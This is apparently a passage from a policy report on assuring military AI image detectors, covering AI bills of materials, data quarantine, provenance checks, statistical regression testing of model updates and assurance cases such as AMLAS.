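Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that current tools can record a graph like this. They argue that in-toto and SLSA, the frameworks for attesting build steps, assume that each product has one parent and that each step always gives the same result, whereas a model made by merging or imitating others has several parents. The point about parents seems overstated, since an in-toto attestation can list several inputs. Their other worry, which is more serious for an army, is that a base-model maker, a labelling firm, a contractor and an integrator would all have to keep records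 at the same level of detail and refer to the same files in the same way, and no convention for this exists yet.

### Checking data when it arrives

A record of a bad batch is most useful if somebody checks the batch before training. The joint guidance led by Australia has moved in this direction. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* described AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) as emerging, and its steps for bringing in AI products did not include asking for one. The Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM or equivalent documentation. The change came in March 2026, when agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States joined the guidance.

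The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a list of the changes, identifies data quarantine and model performance testing as key additions. Under the quarantine rule, an organisation puts outside data on an isolated system, automatically tests it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and moves it to its own network only after it passes.

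An automated test might not catch the mislabelled trucks. An obvious test would compare the new labels with the existing detector's output and flag any disagreements for review. The army is retraining because that detector fails on striped trucks, so the test would flag correct labels as well as wrong ones.

Paying a second firm to relabel a random sample would work better. If 3 per cent of the labels in $B_7$ are wrong, a sample of 100 pictures contains at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, that probability falls to about 10 per cent. The second firm also has to be independent of the first, and the army can check this only if it has a record of who labelled what.

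The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to test a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and to treat unexpected results as a possible sign of poisoning or drift (loss of performance as real-world data becomes less like the training data). It warns that comparing the results is useless if somebody has tampered with the reference data, so the test pictures need their own AIBOM entry and hash. It also recommends that organisations keep a registry of the exact model versions they have verified, tested and approved.

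The guidance gives little evidence of how often poisoning happens. The 2025 version cited research in which around 25 per cent of organisations had been victims. The revision refers only to "several organisations", so the original figure is probably best ignored.

### Showing that the stated data produced the weights

An AIBOM can hold one hash for the pictures and another for the weights, but neither shows that these pictures produced these weights. Repeating the training rarely proves it either, because small rounding differences grow over many thousands of steps and the second run produces weights with a different hash. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a different graphics driver or system library can change the result. If the army repeats the contractor's run and gets a different hash, it therefore can't tell whether there was tampering.

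The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that users could build a model from its released components and verify it with a checksum. To reproduce trained weights exactly, the user needs matching hardware and software as well as a fixed order of arithmetic.

One way round the problem is to reduce the part of the process that nobody can repeat. Resizing the pictures, converting file formats and compressing the weights should give identical files each time if the inputs, tools and settings are the same. The army can repeat these steps itself with little effort and compare hashes. For instance, it could compress the weights c15f… with the calibration pictures $K_2$ and check that it gets the chip file 7be2…. It then has to take the contractor's word only for the training step. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this the most tractable approach.

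The army could also repeat the training several times and check whether the delivered model behaves like the repeats. If five repeated models detect between 89 and 91 per cent of trucks and the delivered model detects 80, something is wrong. Five repeats need five times the computing of the original training, which would be feasible for a truck detector. But a backdoor with a rare trigger barely affects the average, so a tampered model could still score within the range.

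A closer check uses a log of the training run. Say the run has 100,000 steps and the contractor saves the weights every 1,000 steps, which gives 100 segments. An auditor picks a few segments at random, starts from the saved weights $w_t$, repeats the next 1,000 steps on the stated pictures, and checks that the result $\hat{w}$ is close enough to the contractor's next save:

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w_{t+1000} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

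The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding. Researchers call such a log a proof of learning. If each save is 42 megabytes, the size of the uncompressed cucumber detector, the log would be about 4 gigabytes, or perhaps three times that with the running averages that many training methods also keep. Repeating five segments takes 5 per cent of the original computing.

An auditor who repeats only five of the 100 segments could easily miss cheating, though. If the contractor cheated in ten segments, the auditor has a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, and if it cheated in only one, the chance is 5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a single bad segment, the auditor must repeat 95 of them. A careful forger could also spread a change over many segments and stay within $\varepsilon$ each time. And the auditor needs the pictures, which a contractor or an ally may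 refuse to hand over.

Cryptography could in principle remove that last difficulty. With a zero-knowledge proof, the army could verify that a given computation on data with a given hash produced the weights, without seeing the data. Generating such a proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so for now it is practical only for small networks.

Another option is to use a processor that can run a program in a sealed area, measure the code and data that go in, and sign the result with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The army would then trust the chip maker instead of the contractor's administrators. Cesarano and Monperrus note that neither this nor statistical checking exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs. A truck detector that trains on one machine does not need that scale, so a military buyer may be able to do better here than the big AI companies.

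Every method here would approve a model trained on firm Y's wrong labels, provided that the contractor listed $B_7$ truthfully.

### What developers record in practice

According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues of how developers reuse models from Hugging Face found that provenance information on the site was widely incomplete and that publishers rarely signed it. The study predates the common signing format for models, so signing may have become more common since. But a signature doesn't fill in missing entries, and a developer who didn't record the training details in 2023 can't recover them now by repeating the run. The contractor in the example started from a public model with such gaps, so its AIBOM has "unknown" beside the base model's pictures.

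Cesarano and Monperrus measure how much code AI systems use, but they support their claim that the lineage of AI models is mostly untraceable with argument and cases such as LAION-5B. Those cases are persuasive about public models but provide little evidence about the records defence contractors keep privately. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally already, perhaps in anticipation of government requirements. They don't name the contractors, and nobody seems to have published a check of how complete such records are.

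### False, secret and unused records

A contractor can write a false AIBOM as easily as a true one, either deliberately or without knowing it. Early in 2026, attackers got into the release process of LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting software to AI models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised build system can insert malicious code and still issue valid signatures. A compromised training server would likewise sign a clean record for a poisoned model. CISA accepts that a signature on an SBOM shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it, but leaves its accuracy to other checks. A buyer can scan a delivered program for components missing from the SBOM, but scanning a truck detector's weights would not produce a list of the pictures used to train it.

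Supporters reply that a false record is still better than none because it commits the supplier to a specific set of data. If the AIBOM contains the hash of $B_7$, the contractor must be able to produce a set of pictures with that hash whenever an inspector asks, and it cannot quietly fix the labels afterwards. Friedman and Leiserson argue that contract law and the laws on false claims deter false records if the requirements are clear. This is a reasonable deterrent for a careless or greedy supplier, but not for a foreign agent at the labelling firm who will have left before any lawsuit. To guard against such an agent, the army has to rely on relabelling samples and on testing.

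Secrecy is the more awkward problem in defence. Ukraine lets allies train models on its combat footage but not download it. An opponent who read an AIBOM listing thousands of pictures of striped trucks would learn that painting stripes on his trucks no longer fools the model. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest model makers also treat their training data as a trade secret, so the entries on origin and lineage will be missing for the most widely used models.

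A record need not reveal the data, however. The contractor can list a secret batch by its hash alone, and a cleared inspector can check the hash against the pictures in a secure room. Plain hashes of single pictures leak a little information, because anyone who already holds a picture can hash it and look for a match. Adding a secret random number $r$ before hashing, so that the entry is $H(r, x)$ instead of $H(x)$, prevents this. Where even a hash would reveal too much, advice for manufacturers on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, would also suit a defence contract: a third party can hold the details in escrow, an outside firm can review them, or the supplier can disclose more to some readers than to others.

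If a supplier still refuses, the gap should go on record. CISA asks SBOM authors to state whether they do not know a piece of information or are withholding it, and says that buyers may treat a record as incomplete if essential parts are withheld. An army might therefore accept, after extra testing, an old public base model whose training pictures nobody can now identify, but turn down a supplier who knows the answer and won't give it. With either kind of gap, if somebody later finds a poisoned picture set on the web, the army will not be able to tell whether its base model was trained on it.

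A service that runs on the supplier's own computers is harder to record because the buyer has no file to hash. An AIBOM entry for such a service can hold little more than a name and a date. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent within three months, while customers had no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version.

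Critics also suspect that most AIBOMs will sit unread. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group partly agrees, saying that an AIBOM is not sufficient by itself and must feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Scanning works for ordinary code because researchers publish flaws in public databases under standard identifiers, so a program can compare each new entry with every SBOM a buyer holds. No public database of similar standing covers bad batches of images or poisoned base models, so an army would have to keep its own and persuade allies to contribute.

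Friedman and Leiserson want contracts to require suppliers, when new information about a risk appears, to work out whether and how it affects them and what to do about it. They also want buyers to be able to ask suppliers specific questions. Their example is a US law that will require government contractors to certify, from December 2027, that they use no chips from three named Chinese companies. Similarly, the army could ask whether firm Y labelled any of the pictures used to train any model it has bought, and set a deadline for the answer.

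The army could automate the more routine decisions by keeping a recall list of hashes and having its release server refuse any model with a recalled batch among its ancestors. For models already in use on aircraft, someone must decide in advance who may order their withdrawal and on what evidence. An aircraft that misclassifies some striped trucks as civilian may still be more useful to a commander than no aircraft, but the AIBOM contains nothing to help the commander estimate how many trucks it misclassifies.

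## The view that every update must be tested afresh

The only way to find out how many trucks the detector misses is to test it. Supporters of this view think the army must test it again after every update, because the old results come from weights that the aircraft no longer carries.

Their case starts from how testers normally generalise from a few results. If an engine runs well at 2,000 metres and at 4,000, engineers expect it to run well at 3,000, because they understand how thinner air affects engines. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the US Department of Defense's test office, explains that such interpolation needs a performance envelope that testers can describe, and that machine learning lacks the theory to supply one. A detector that finds green trucks at noon and at dusk could still miss them at four o'clock, when their shadows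 fall differently.

The detector uses nearly all its weights on every picture, so retraining it on striped trucks can also change whether it labels a plain green one "military truck" or "civilian lorry". Even repeating the training on the same pictures can produce a different model, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to allow for that.

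However, Pentagon doctrine does not require a complete retest. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, so an army could not test everything even for the first release. The guidebook also says that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from test results. Slides on the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, conclude that evaluators will have to judge capabilities and risks beyond the conditions they tested, which will change what tests cost and how long they take.

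The manual lets each programme decide when an update needs new tests. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, and test plans must identify the regression tests (checks that whatever used to work still works) needed for each round of training. The manual covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the truck detector does. It excludes generative AI, so it has no procedures for a chatbot that summarises the aircraft's reports.

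### Dividing up the operating envelope

Testers cannot fly over every possible scene, so they divide the operating envelope into conditions and sample from them. For the truck detector, they might pick four factors with three values each: paint (green, zebra, swirls), height (low, medium, high), light (bright, overcast, dusk) and background (open field, woodland edge, town). That gives $3^4 = 81$ conditions.

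Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense's manual names as a suitable method, can reduce the number of flights. Nine well-chosen conditions out of the 81 include every pair of values once, such as swirls with dusk, or dusk with town. Nine flights would therefore give the testers at least one chance to observe any fault that depends on two factors. They could easily miss a fault that appears only with swirls at dusk beside woodland, because the nine flights include just a third of the three-way combinations.

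The testers then need an overall figure. If the detector finds a share $\hat{p}_k$ of the trucks in condition $k$, and the army expects a share $W_k$ of all trucks to be in that condition, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_k W_k \, \hat{p}_k$$

Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of green trucks, 90 per cent of zebra-striped ones and 60 per cent of those with swirls, and the army expects half the trucks to be green, 30 per cent striped and 20 per cent swirled. The detector would then find 86.5 per cent of trucks overall. But the opponent chooses the shares $W_k$. If he paints swirls on every truck, the detector will find 60 per cent of them, so the army should treat the detection rate in the worst condition as at least as important as the average.

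The manual asks testers to define the operational space, collect evidence and give a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. It also suggests measuring how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures and how closely they match the place where the system will operate. A detector could score 99 per cent on a test set that contains no trucks at dusk, and that score would not show whether it can detect them.

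### What each kind of test can show

Each way of testing leaves out some part of the real situation.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Run stored, labelled pictures through the model | Accuracy in each condition, and differences between versions | The chip, the operator, and scenes nobody has photographed |
| Simulation | Fly a virtual aircraft over artificial scenes | Rare or dangerous conditions, and the effect of changing one factor at a time | Anything the simulator draws wrongly, such as the shine of wet paint |
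| Hardware-in-the-loop | Feed recorded or simulated video to the real chip and its software | Damage from compression, delays and crashes | The lens, vibration and the operator |
| Field | Fly the aircraft over real vehicles, with operators at their screens | How the whole system performs, including the people | Most conditions, because flights are few, and whatever the enemy does differently |

A laboratory test on the full-size weights would have missed the cucumber detector's failure after compression. The manual tells testers to consider how compression or conversion affects the model when they evaluate it inside its system. It also encourages them to combine test methods, such as flying a real aircraft among simulated vehicles, so that they can explore failures safely.

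Field tests are the most expensive, but they can show how an update affects the operator. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do. An operator who has learned that the detector misses trucks under trees will search the trees by eye. If the next version finds those trucks but misses some in towns, the operator will search the wrong place out of habit, even if the model is better on average.

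### How many trials a release needs

Suppose the army wants to be confident that the detector labels a civilian bus as a military truck less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

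The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 buses without a mistake. If the detector gets one wrong, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

At five minutes of flying per bus, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Establishing the same bound separately in each of the 81 conditions would take 243,000 trials.

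The trials also have to be independent. A camera that films a bus for one second might deliver 30 frames, but if it gets the first frame right it will probably get the other 29 right as well. When $m$ frames come from each pass and the results within a pass have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 passes of 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames are worth about 110 trials, and a clean result supports a bound of only 2.7 per cent. A contractor who reports "3,000 frames without error" may have shown very little.

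Even a proper test of this size can give the wrong result. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A much better model, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, so the army would reject about a quarter of such updates unless it allowed a few failures and ran more trials to compensate.

Claims about common events take much less testing to check. If the detector finds about 90 per cent of trucks, a test on 100 of them measures that rate to within about 6 percentage points either way, and a test on 1,000 to within about 2. A few days on a range can therefore support the claim that the detector finds nine in ten trucks, but the claim about buses will also need laboratory pictures or simulation. All these figures assume that the trials are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. Testing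 3,000 ordinary buses, for example, would not show how the detector responds to a bus that carries a backdoor's trigger.

### Counting what an update breaks

The army usually has a model in service already, so it can run the old and new versions on the same pictures and compare their answers one by one. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2020 paper on updating image classifiers, supplies the standard vocabulary. A positive flip is a picture that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate over $N$ pictures as

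$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}_i$ is a model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies the same measure to a new model that has trained on more data than the old one, which is the army's situation after it adds striped trucks.

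Suppose the testers have 1,000 pictures. The old detector gets 920 right and the new one 940.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 895 | 25 | 920 |
| Old model wrong | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The new model has gained 45 pictures and lost 25, so its negative flip rate is 2.5 per cent. To check whether the overall gain could be luck, the testers can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pictures on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the two models were equally good, those 70 pictures would split about evenly. The test statistic is

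$$\frac{(45-25)^2}{45+25} = \frac{400}{70} \approx 5.7$$

which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The improvement is probably real. Had the testers used a separate set of 1,000 pictures for each model and got the same two scores, the corresponding statistic would have been about 3.1, too low to rule out luck. Comparing the models on the same pictures gets more information from the same number of them.

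A report that accuracy rose from 92 to 94 per cent would not show the 25 lost pictures. Accuracy reflects only the difference between gains and losses, so a new model with 20 gains and no losses would also score 94 per cent, as would one with 80 gains and 60 losses. McNemar's test does not help here, because it checks whether the new model is better on average.

Whether the losses matter depends on what they have in common. Suppose all 45 gains are striped trucks and all 25 losses are green trucks under trees. The test set has 100 green trucks under trees, of which the old model found 85 and the new one finds 60. The detection rate for these trucks has fallen by 25 percentage points while the overall score has risen, and an opponent who noticed could undo the army's gains by painting his trucks green again.

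The negative flip rate also weights every loss equally. Missing a truck may give the army less warning, whereas a new model that starts calling a civilian lorry a military truck could get the driver killed. The testers should therefore count flips separately for each condition and type of mistake, and set separate limits. Under the $3/n$ rule, they need about 300 pictures of green trucks under trees, without a single negative flip, to show that an update loses fewer than 1 per cent of them.

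*ELODI* (2022), a paper on reducing negative flips, warns that new errors may also disrupt later processing steps or cause friction with users, even when the error rate falls. Its method trains a single model to have the low flip rate of an ensemble, a group of models that decide together. The single model needs less computation to run, which would suit a small onboard chip. An update can also weaken resistance to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to cover this, so testers should repeat their attacks on the new model as well as their tests on ordinary pictures.

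Comparing two versions has a practical advantage when labels are scarce. The manual describes differential testing, in which testers run similar programs on the same input and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. In the example, the two detectors disagree on the 70 flipped pictures and on at most another 35 that both get wrong. The army could run both versions on unlabelled footage, pay someone to label only the disagreements, about a tenth of the pictures, and still find every negative flip. An analyst can also look through 25 lost pictures in a few minutes to see whether they have something in common or were mislabelled.

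### How a test set wears out

A test set becomes less informative each time somebody uses its results to choose or improve a model. Suppose the contractor retrains the detector 20 times with different settings, and all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 94 per cent. On a test of 1,000 pictures, each score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95.4 per cent on average. If the contractor submits that version, the detector will appear to have improved by 1.4 points although its true accuracy is unchanged. Models trained on the same pictures share many mistakes, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

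Repeated attempts at a fixed threshold work in the same way. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 clean trials. If the contractor can submit 20 such models and the army runs new trials for each, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the army would have to require about 6,000 clean trials per attempt.

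Well-meant feedback does more damage, because if the testers show the contractor which pictures the detector got wrong, the contractor will naturally add similar ones to the training set. The next version will then score higher on the test but may not do better at the front. A contractor who has the test pictures but not their labels can also work out the labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises or falls.

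The manual deals with this by separating four sets of data. Developers learn from the training set and tune the model on the validation set. They share a test set with the testers, so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers also keep an independent test set, which they never share. It has no pictures in common with the other sets and includes both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. According to the manual, this set should grow more comprehensive over time.

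Banning pictures shared between the training and test sets does not guarantee a fair test. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are different files with different hashes, but a model trained on one will have little trouble with the other. Splitting the data by flight or place is safer than splitting it by frame. The testers also need to see the training data to check for overlap, and the manual requires the programme manager to arrange this access. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, tells testers that they will almost certainly get the split wrong the first time and should save some data for later.

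Somebody other than the contractor should own the independent set, because the contractor's payment may depend on the score. The manual assigns it to the test organisations and a "trusted agent". Independent ownership also helps against an intruder on the contractor's network, who cannot adjust a tampered model to pass a test he has never seen. But the owner has to restrict what the contractor learns from the results, for example by reporting only a pass or fail on the secret pictures, limiting attempts and retiring some pictures after each release. The army must also keep its old models so that it can run them on the replacement pictures and still count flips.

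### Whose results count

Testing every update costs more if each armed service repeats the others' work. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a policy paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, Courtney (2026) observes that each US service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough, including sample sizes and which statistical methods are valid. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

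Some of that repetition is useful. A ship's turbine has a different operating envelope, and a second team with its own pictures or measurements can find what the first one missed. Repeating tests just because the paperwork differs is wasteful. Courtney wants common formats for describing models and datasets, since testers have to convert data with unfamiliar labelling conventions before they can start.

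Courtney also complains that the manual does not make deliberate attacks on a model a formal phase of model testing. The gap is narrower than it appears in the paper, because the manual's rules for live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack, already require attacks by data poisoning, evasion and extraction (stealing information from a model). Attacks are optional only in the earlier tests of the model by itself, but this means a programme could still discover after months of integration that a few painted shapes defeat its detector.

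### Keeping pace with frequent updates

Critics object that full retesting is too slow. An opponent can repaint trucks overnight and a contractor can retrain the detector in days, but a bus trial of 250 flying hours for each weekly release would need 13,000 hours a year. The pressure to move quickly is growing. In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Secretary of War called for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their release. Delay also harms people, because aircraft keep flying during the tests with a detector known to miss striped trucks.

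Supporters reply that much of the work can be automated. The manual calls for testers to automate as much as they can, and CDAO wants tests built into the retraining pipeline so that each new model goes through the whole test plan as soon as it exists. CDAO's shared testing tools, developed under a project called JATIC, began with image classification and object detection, which the aircraft needs. They include programs that degrade pictures as a real sensor would and programs that look for wrong labels. Once the pictures exist, rerunning a test on 3,000 of them takes minutes.

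Collecting the pictures is harder. If the opponent invents a new paint pattern this week, last month's test set does not contain it, and someone must photograph and label enough examples for both training and testing. The two sets must also come from different flights. An army with only 400 pictures of the new pattern must decide how many to hold back for testing, and the detector cannot learn from those. JATIC also covers only tests of the model itself, so it does not help with hardware or field tests.

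Simulation can supply pictures of trucks that nobody has photographed, in any light and at any height, but running more trials does not correct a faulty simulator. After 100,000 trials without a failure, testers can say that the detector fails less than 3 times in 100,000 in the simulator. If the simulator draws every bus too clean, the failure rate for muddy buses could be far higher. The manual requires formal validation of simulations for this reason. Testers also have to check whether the detector was trained on pictures from the same simulator, since it may have learned to recognise the simulator's style.

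The remaining reply is to match the test to the risk, and the manual calls for risk assessments to decide the scope of testing. Courtney proposes three tiers. Low-risk office tools would get automated certification within 72 hours. Models that support a mission, such as aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Safety-critical models, including those for targeting, would go through the full process. The same truck detector could belong in the middle tier when it helps an analyst and in the top tier when it guides a weapon. Courtney acknowledges that the paper includes no trial of the scheme and no cost estimates, so the 72 hours and 15 days are targets.

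These tiers reflect what a model is for but not how much an update has changed it. An army would want to consider both. It might accept a recompressed detector after a laboratory comparison and a test on the real chip, ask for range flights after fine-tuning, and run the full test campaign for a new base model. Pentagon programmes have little guidance for setting such requirements. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's main route for buying software gives weak or no direction on what should trigger retraining and how to manage drift.

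The approach is also somewhat circular, because the army has to know that an update changed little before it can choose a light test, and it learns that by testing. Counting flips on a broad set of pictures is a quick way to begin. If the new detector fails on three pictures in 1,000 that the old one got right, and they have nothing in common, a short test may be enough. If it misses 25 trucks under trees that the old one found, that would justify sending an aircraft back to the range. That judgement still depends on whether the army's pictures reveal the changes. It also leaves open how much of the old evidence still counts, which advocates of assurance cases try to settle by argument.

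## The view that earlier evidence can be reused through a structured argument

When the army installs the retrained detector, the aircraft keeps its camera, radio, update program and operators, and most of what testers learned about those is still true. Supporters of assurance cases therefore want to re-examine only the claims that an update affects. This requires a record of which evidence supports which claim. If the army has only a folder of 40 test reports, it cannot tell which ones the update has made outdated, so it has to repeat all the tests or guess.

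### What an assurance case contains

The top claim in the aircraft's case might be that, by day in open country, the aircraft finds at least nine in ten military trucks and labels fewer than one in 1,000 civilian buses as military. Narrower claims support this one, and evidence such as a table of test results or a proof about the update program supports the narrower claims.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the other parts of a case in Assurance 2.0, a version of the method. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, for example that a detection rate measured on the range also holds at the front. A side claim gives a reason to trust that rule, such as that the range and the front have similar vegetation. A defeater is a recorded doubt, such as "the range has no mud". A case also includes assumptions, for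 example that the army will fly the aircraft only by day.

As *CoDefeater* (2024) points out, these arguments are usually inductive, so the narrower claims support the one above without making it certain. If a case depends on four claims, and reviewers are 90 per cent sure of each and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true.

To see what an update affects, let $D(e)$ be the set of things on which a piece of evidence $e$ depends, such as a file of weights, a set of pictures or an assumption about the enemy's paint. If the update changes the set $\Delta$, the army must look again at every piece of evidence for which

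$$D(e) \cap \Delta \neq \varnothing$$

and at every claim that the evidence supports, directly or through other claims. The hashes in an AI bill of materials identify the files exactly. Any change to the evidence reopens the top claim, but the army has to repeat only part of the work beneath it.

### York's six stages for a learned component

Engineers wrote assurance cases for railways and power stations long before they wrote them for neural networks. The University of York's method for learned components, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), divides development into six stages and supplies a template argument for each (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*).

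1. Scoping starts from the hazards of the whole system. The team decides what it needs from the detector without yet mentioning any machine-learning measure, and takes account of other safeguards, such as an operator who checks each box.
2. The team turns that need into safety requirements it can measure. These must cover both performance and robustness, and they should reflect harm, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.
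3. For the data, the team sets requirements on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then collects separate pictures for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification pictures look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep those pictures from the developers.
4. The developers train several candidate models, test them on the internal set and log the reasons for their choices.
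5. A sufficiently independent team verifies every safety requirement with at least one test or mathematical proof.
6. In deployment, engineers put the model on the real hardware, check the assumptions that developers made about it, run the system through realistic scenarios and arrange to monitor it in use.

AMLAS does not require complete data. One example in the guidance is a road-sign reader with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, but they want the team to identify the gaps and explain why those gaps do not matter. The method involves considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a component that brakes a car for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence.

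Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and a problem found at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. A recompiled detector might therefore need only deployment, the sixth stage, while a retrained one would have to return to at least the third, because its data has changed. The verification template also includes a claim that the test computer adequately represents the one in service, which recompiling the model puts in doubt. The guidance leaves the team to work out how to support that claim.

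### A framework for the Pentagon

AMLAS covers the learned component, but a buyer also needs to know who accepts the assurance case and what happens after fielding. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed a process for the Pentagon that covers both. They work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The top claim in every assurance case is that the system, within its defined scope, will do what people want without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

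In the first phase, "prepare", the developers describe the need, the system and its learned parts. They divide the top claim into narrower ones and decide what evidence each requires and who will review it. Before the system is final, they also write the rules for later changes. These rules cover monitoring, modifications, version control, incidents and reassessment.

The second phase, "establish", is a loop in which the developers plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results, make improvements and check that the improvements worked. They add the results to the case each time, and the phase ends only when the responsible people have reviewed and accepted the case for the top claim.

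The third phase, "maintain", lasts as long as the system is in service. Its activities run in parallel, some continuously and others only in response to events. Kapusta and colleagues name retraining as a common modification that the rules should cover. They require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone discovers a possible new risk.

The framework should also reduce repeated testing, because developers can use existing safety, security and test reports as evidence in a single assurance case. Kapusta and colleagues add that separate reviews can miss faults that span more than one review's scope. For example, penetration testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group checks whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously.

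The framework sets no thresholds and does not define a "major" change, so each programme has to decide whether adding a few thousand new pictures of trucks counts as one. The framework is a proposal, and its authors say programmes will need more detail before they can apply it.

### The truck detector, retrained and recompiled

Engineers call the search for affected claims change-impact analysis. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews several methods, including one that marks each part of a case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". The same three labels work for the aircraft's case. Suppose the contractor retrains the detector on striped trucks. Months later, the onboard chip goes out of production, and the contractor recompiles the retrained model for a replacement. Recompiling leaves the full-size weights unchanged but produces a new file for the chip.

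| Claim | After retraining | After recompiling for a new chip |
|---|---|---|
| The limits on missed trucks and mislabelled buses suit the way operators use the boxes | Stands | Stands |
| The training and test pictures cover the enemy's paint | Fails as written, because it lists only green | Stands |
| The full-size weights meet both limits on the secret test set | Needs new evidence | Stands, because the hash is the same |
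| The chip file gives nearly the same answers as the full-size weights | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence |
| The onboard chip handles ten pictures a second | Stands if the network has the same structure | Fails as written, because it names the old chip |
| The aircraft loads only packages that the army has signed | Stands | Needs new evidence, because the contractor had to rebuild the update program |
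| Operators know where the detector is weak | Fails, because their notes call it reliable under trees | Stands if the answers barely change |
| The whole aircraft meets both limits in range flights | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence, perhaps from a few flights |

When a claim fails, someone has to rewrite it before anyone collects evidence for it. The claim about paint failed when the enemy first repainted his trucks. If the assurance case had listed the paint as an assumption, the army would have known which claims to doubt.

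Reusing evidence after retraining saves less than the table suggests. Three claims still stand, but they are mostly about ordinary software and the operators' needs. The army has to repeat all the costly tests of what the detector recognises. It can keep the means of testing, because the labels on old pictures are still correct, a validated simulator is still valid for the scenes it covered, and the survey of the range has not changed. Reuse saves more after recompiling, since the results for the full-size weights carry over.

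A simple inequality shows how they carry over. Suppose the old version labels a share $p_{\text{old}}$ of pictures correctly, and the two versions give different answers on a share $d$. Whenever the new version gets a picture wrong that the old one got right, they must disagree, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \ge p_{\text{old}} - d$$

If the full-size weights are right on 94 per cent of pictures and the recompiled file gives a different answer on 3 per cent, the recompiled file is right on at least 91 per cent, apart from sampling error. The pictures used for the comparison don't need labels, but they must be of the same kind as those in the original test.

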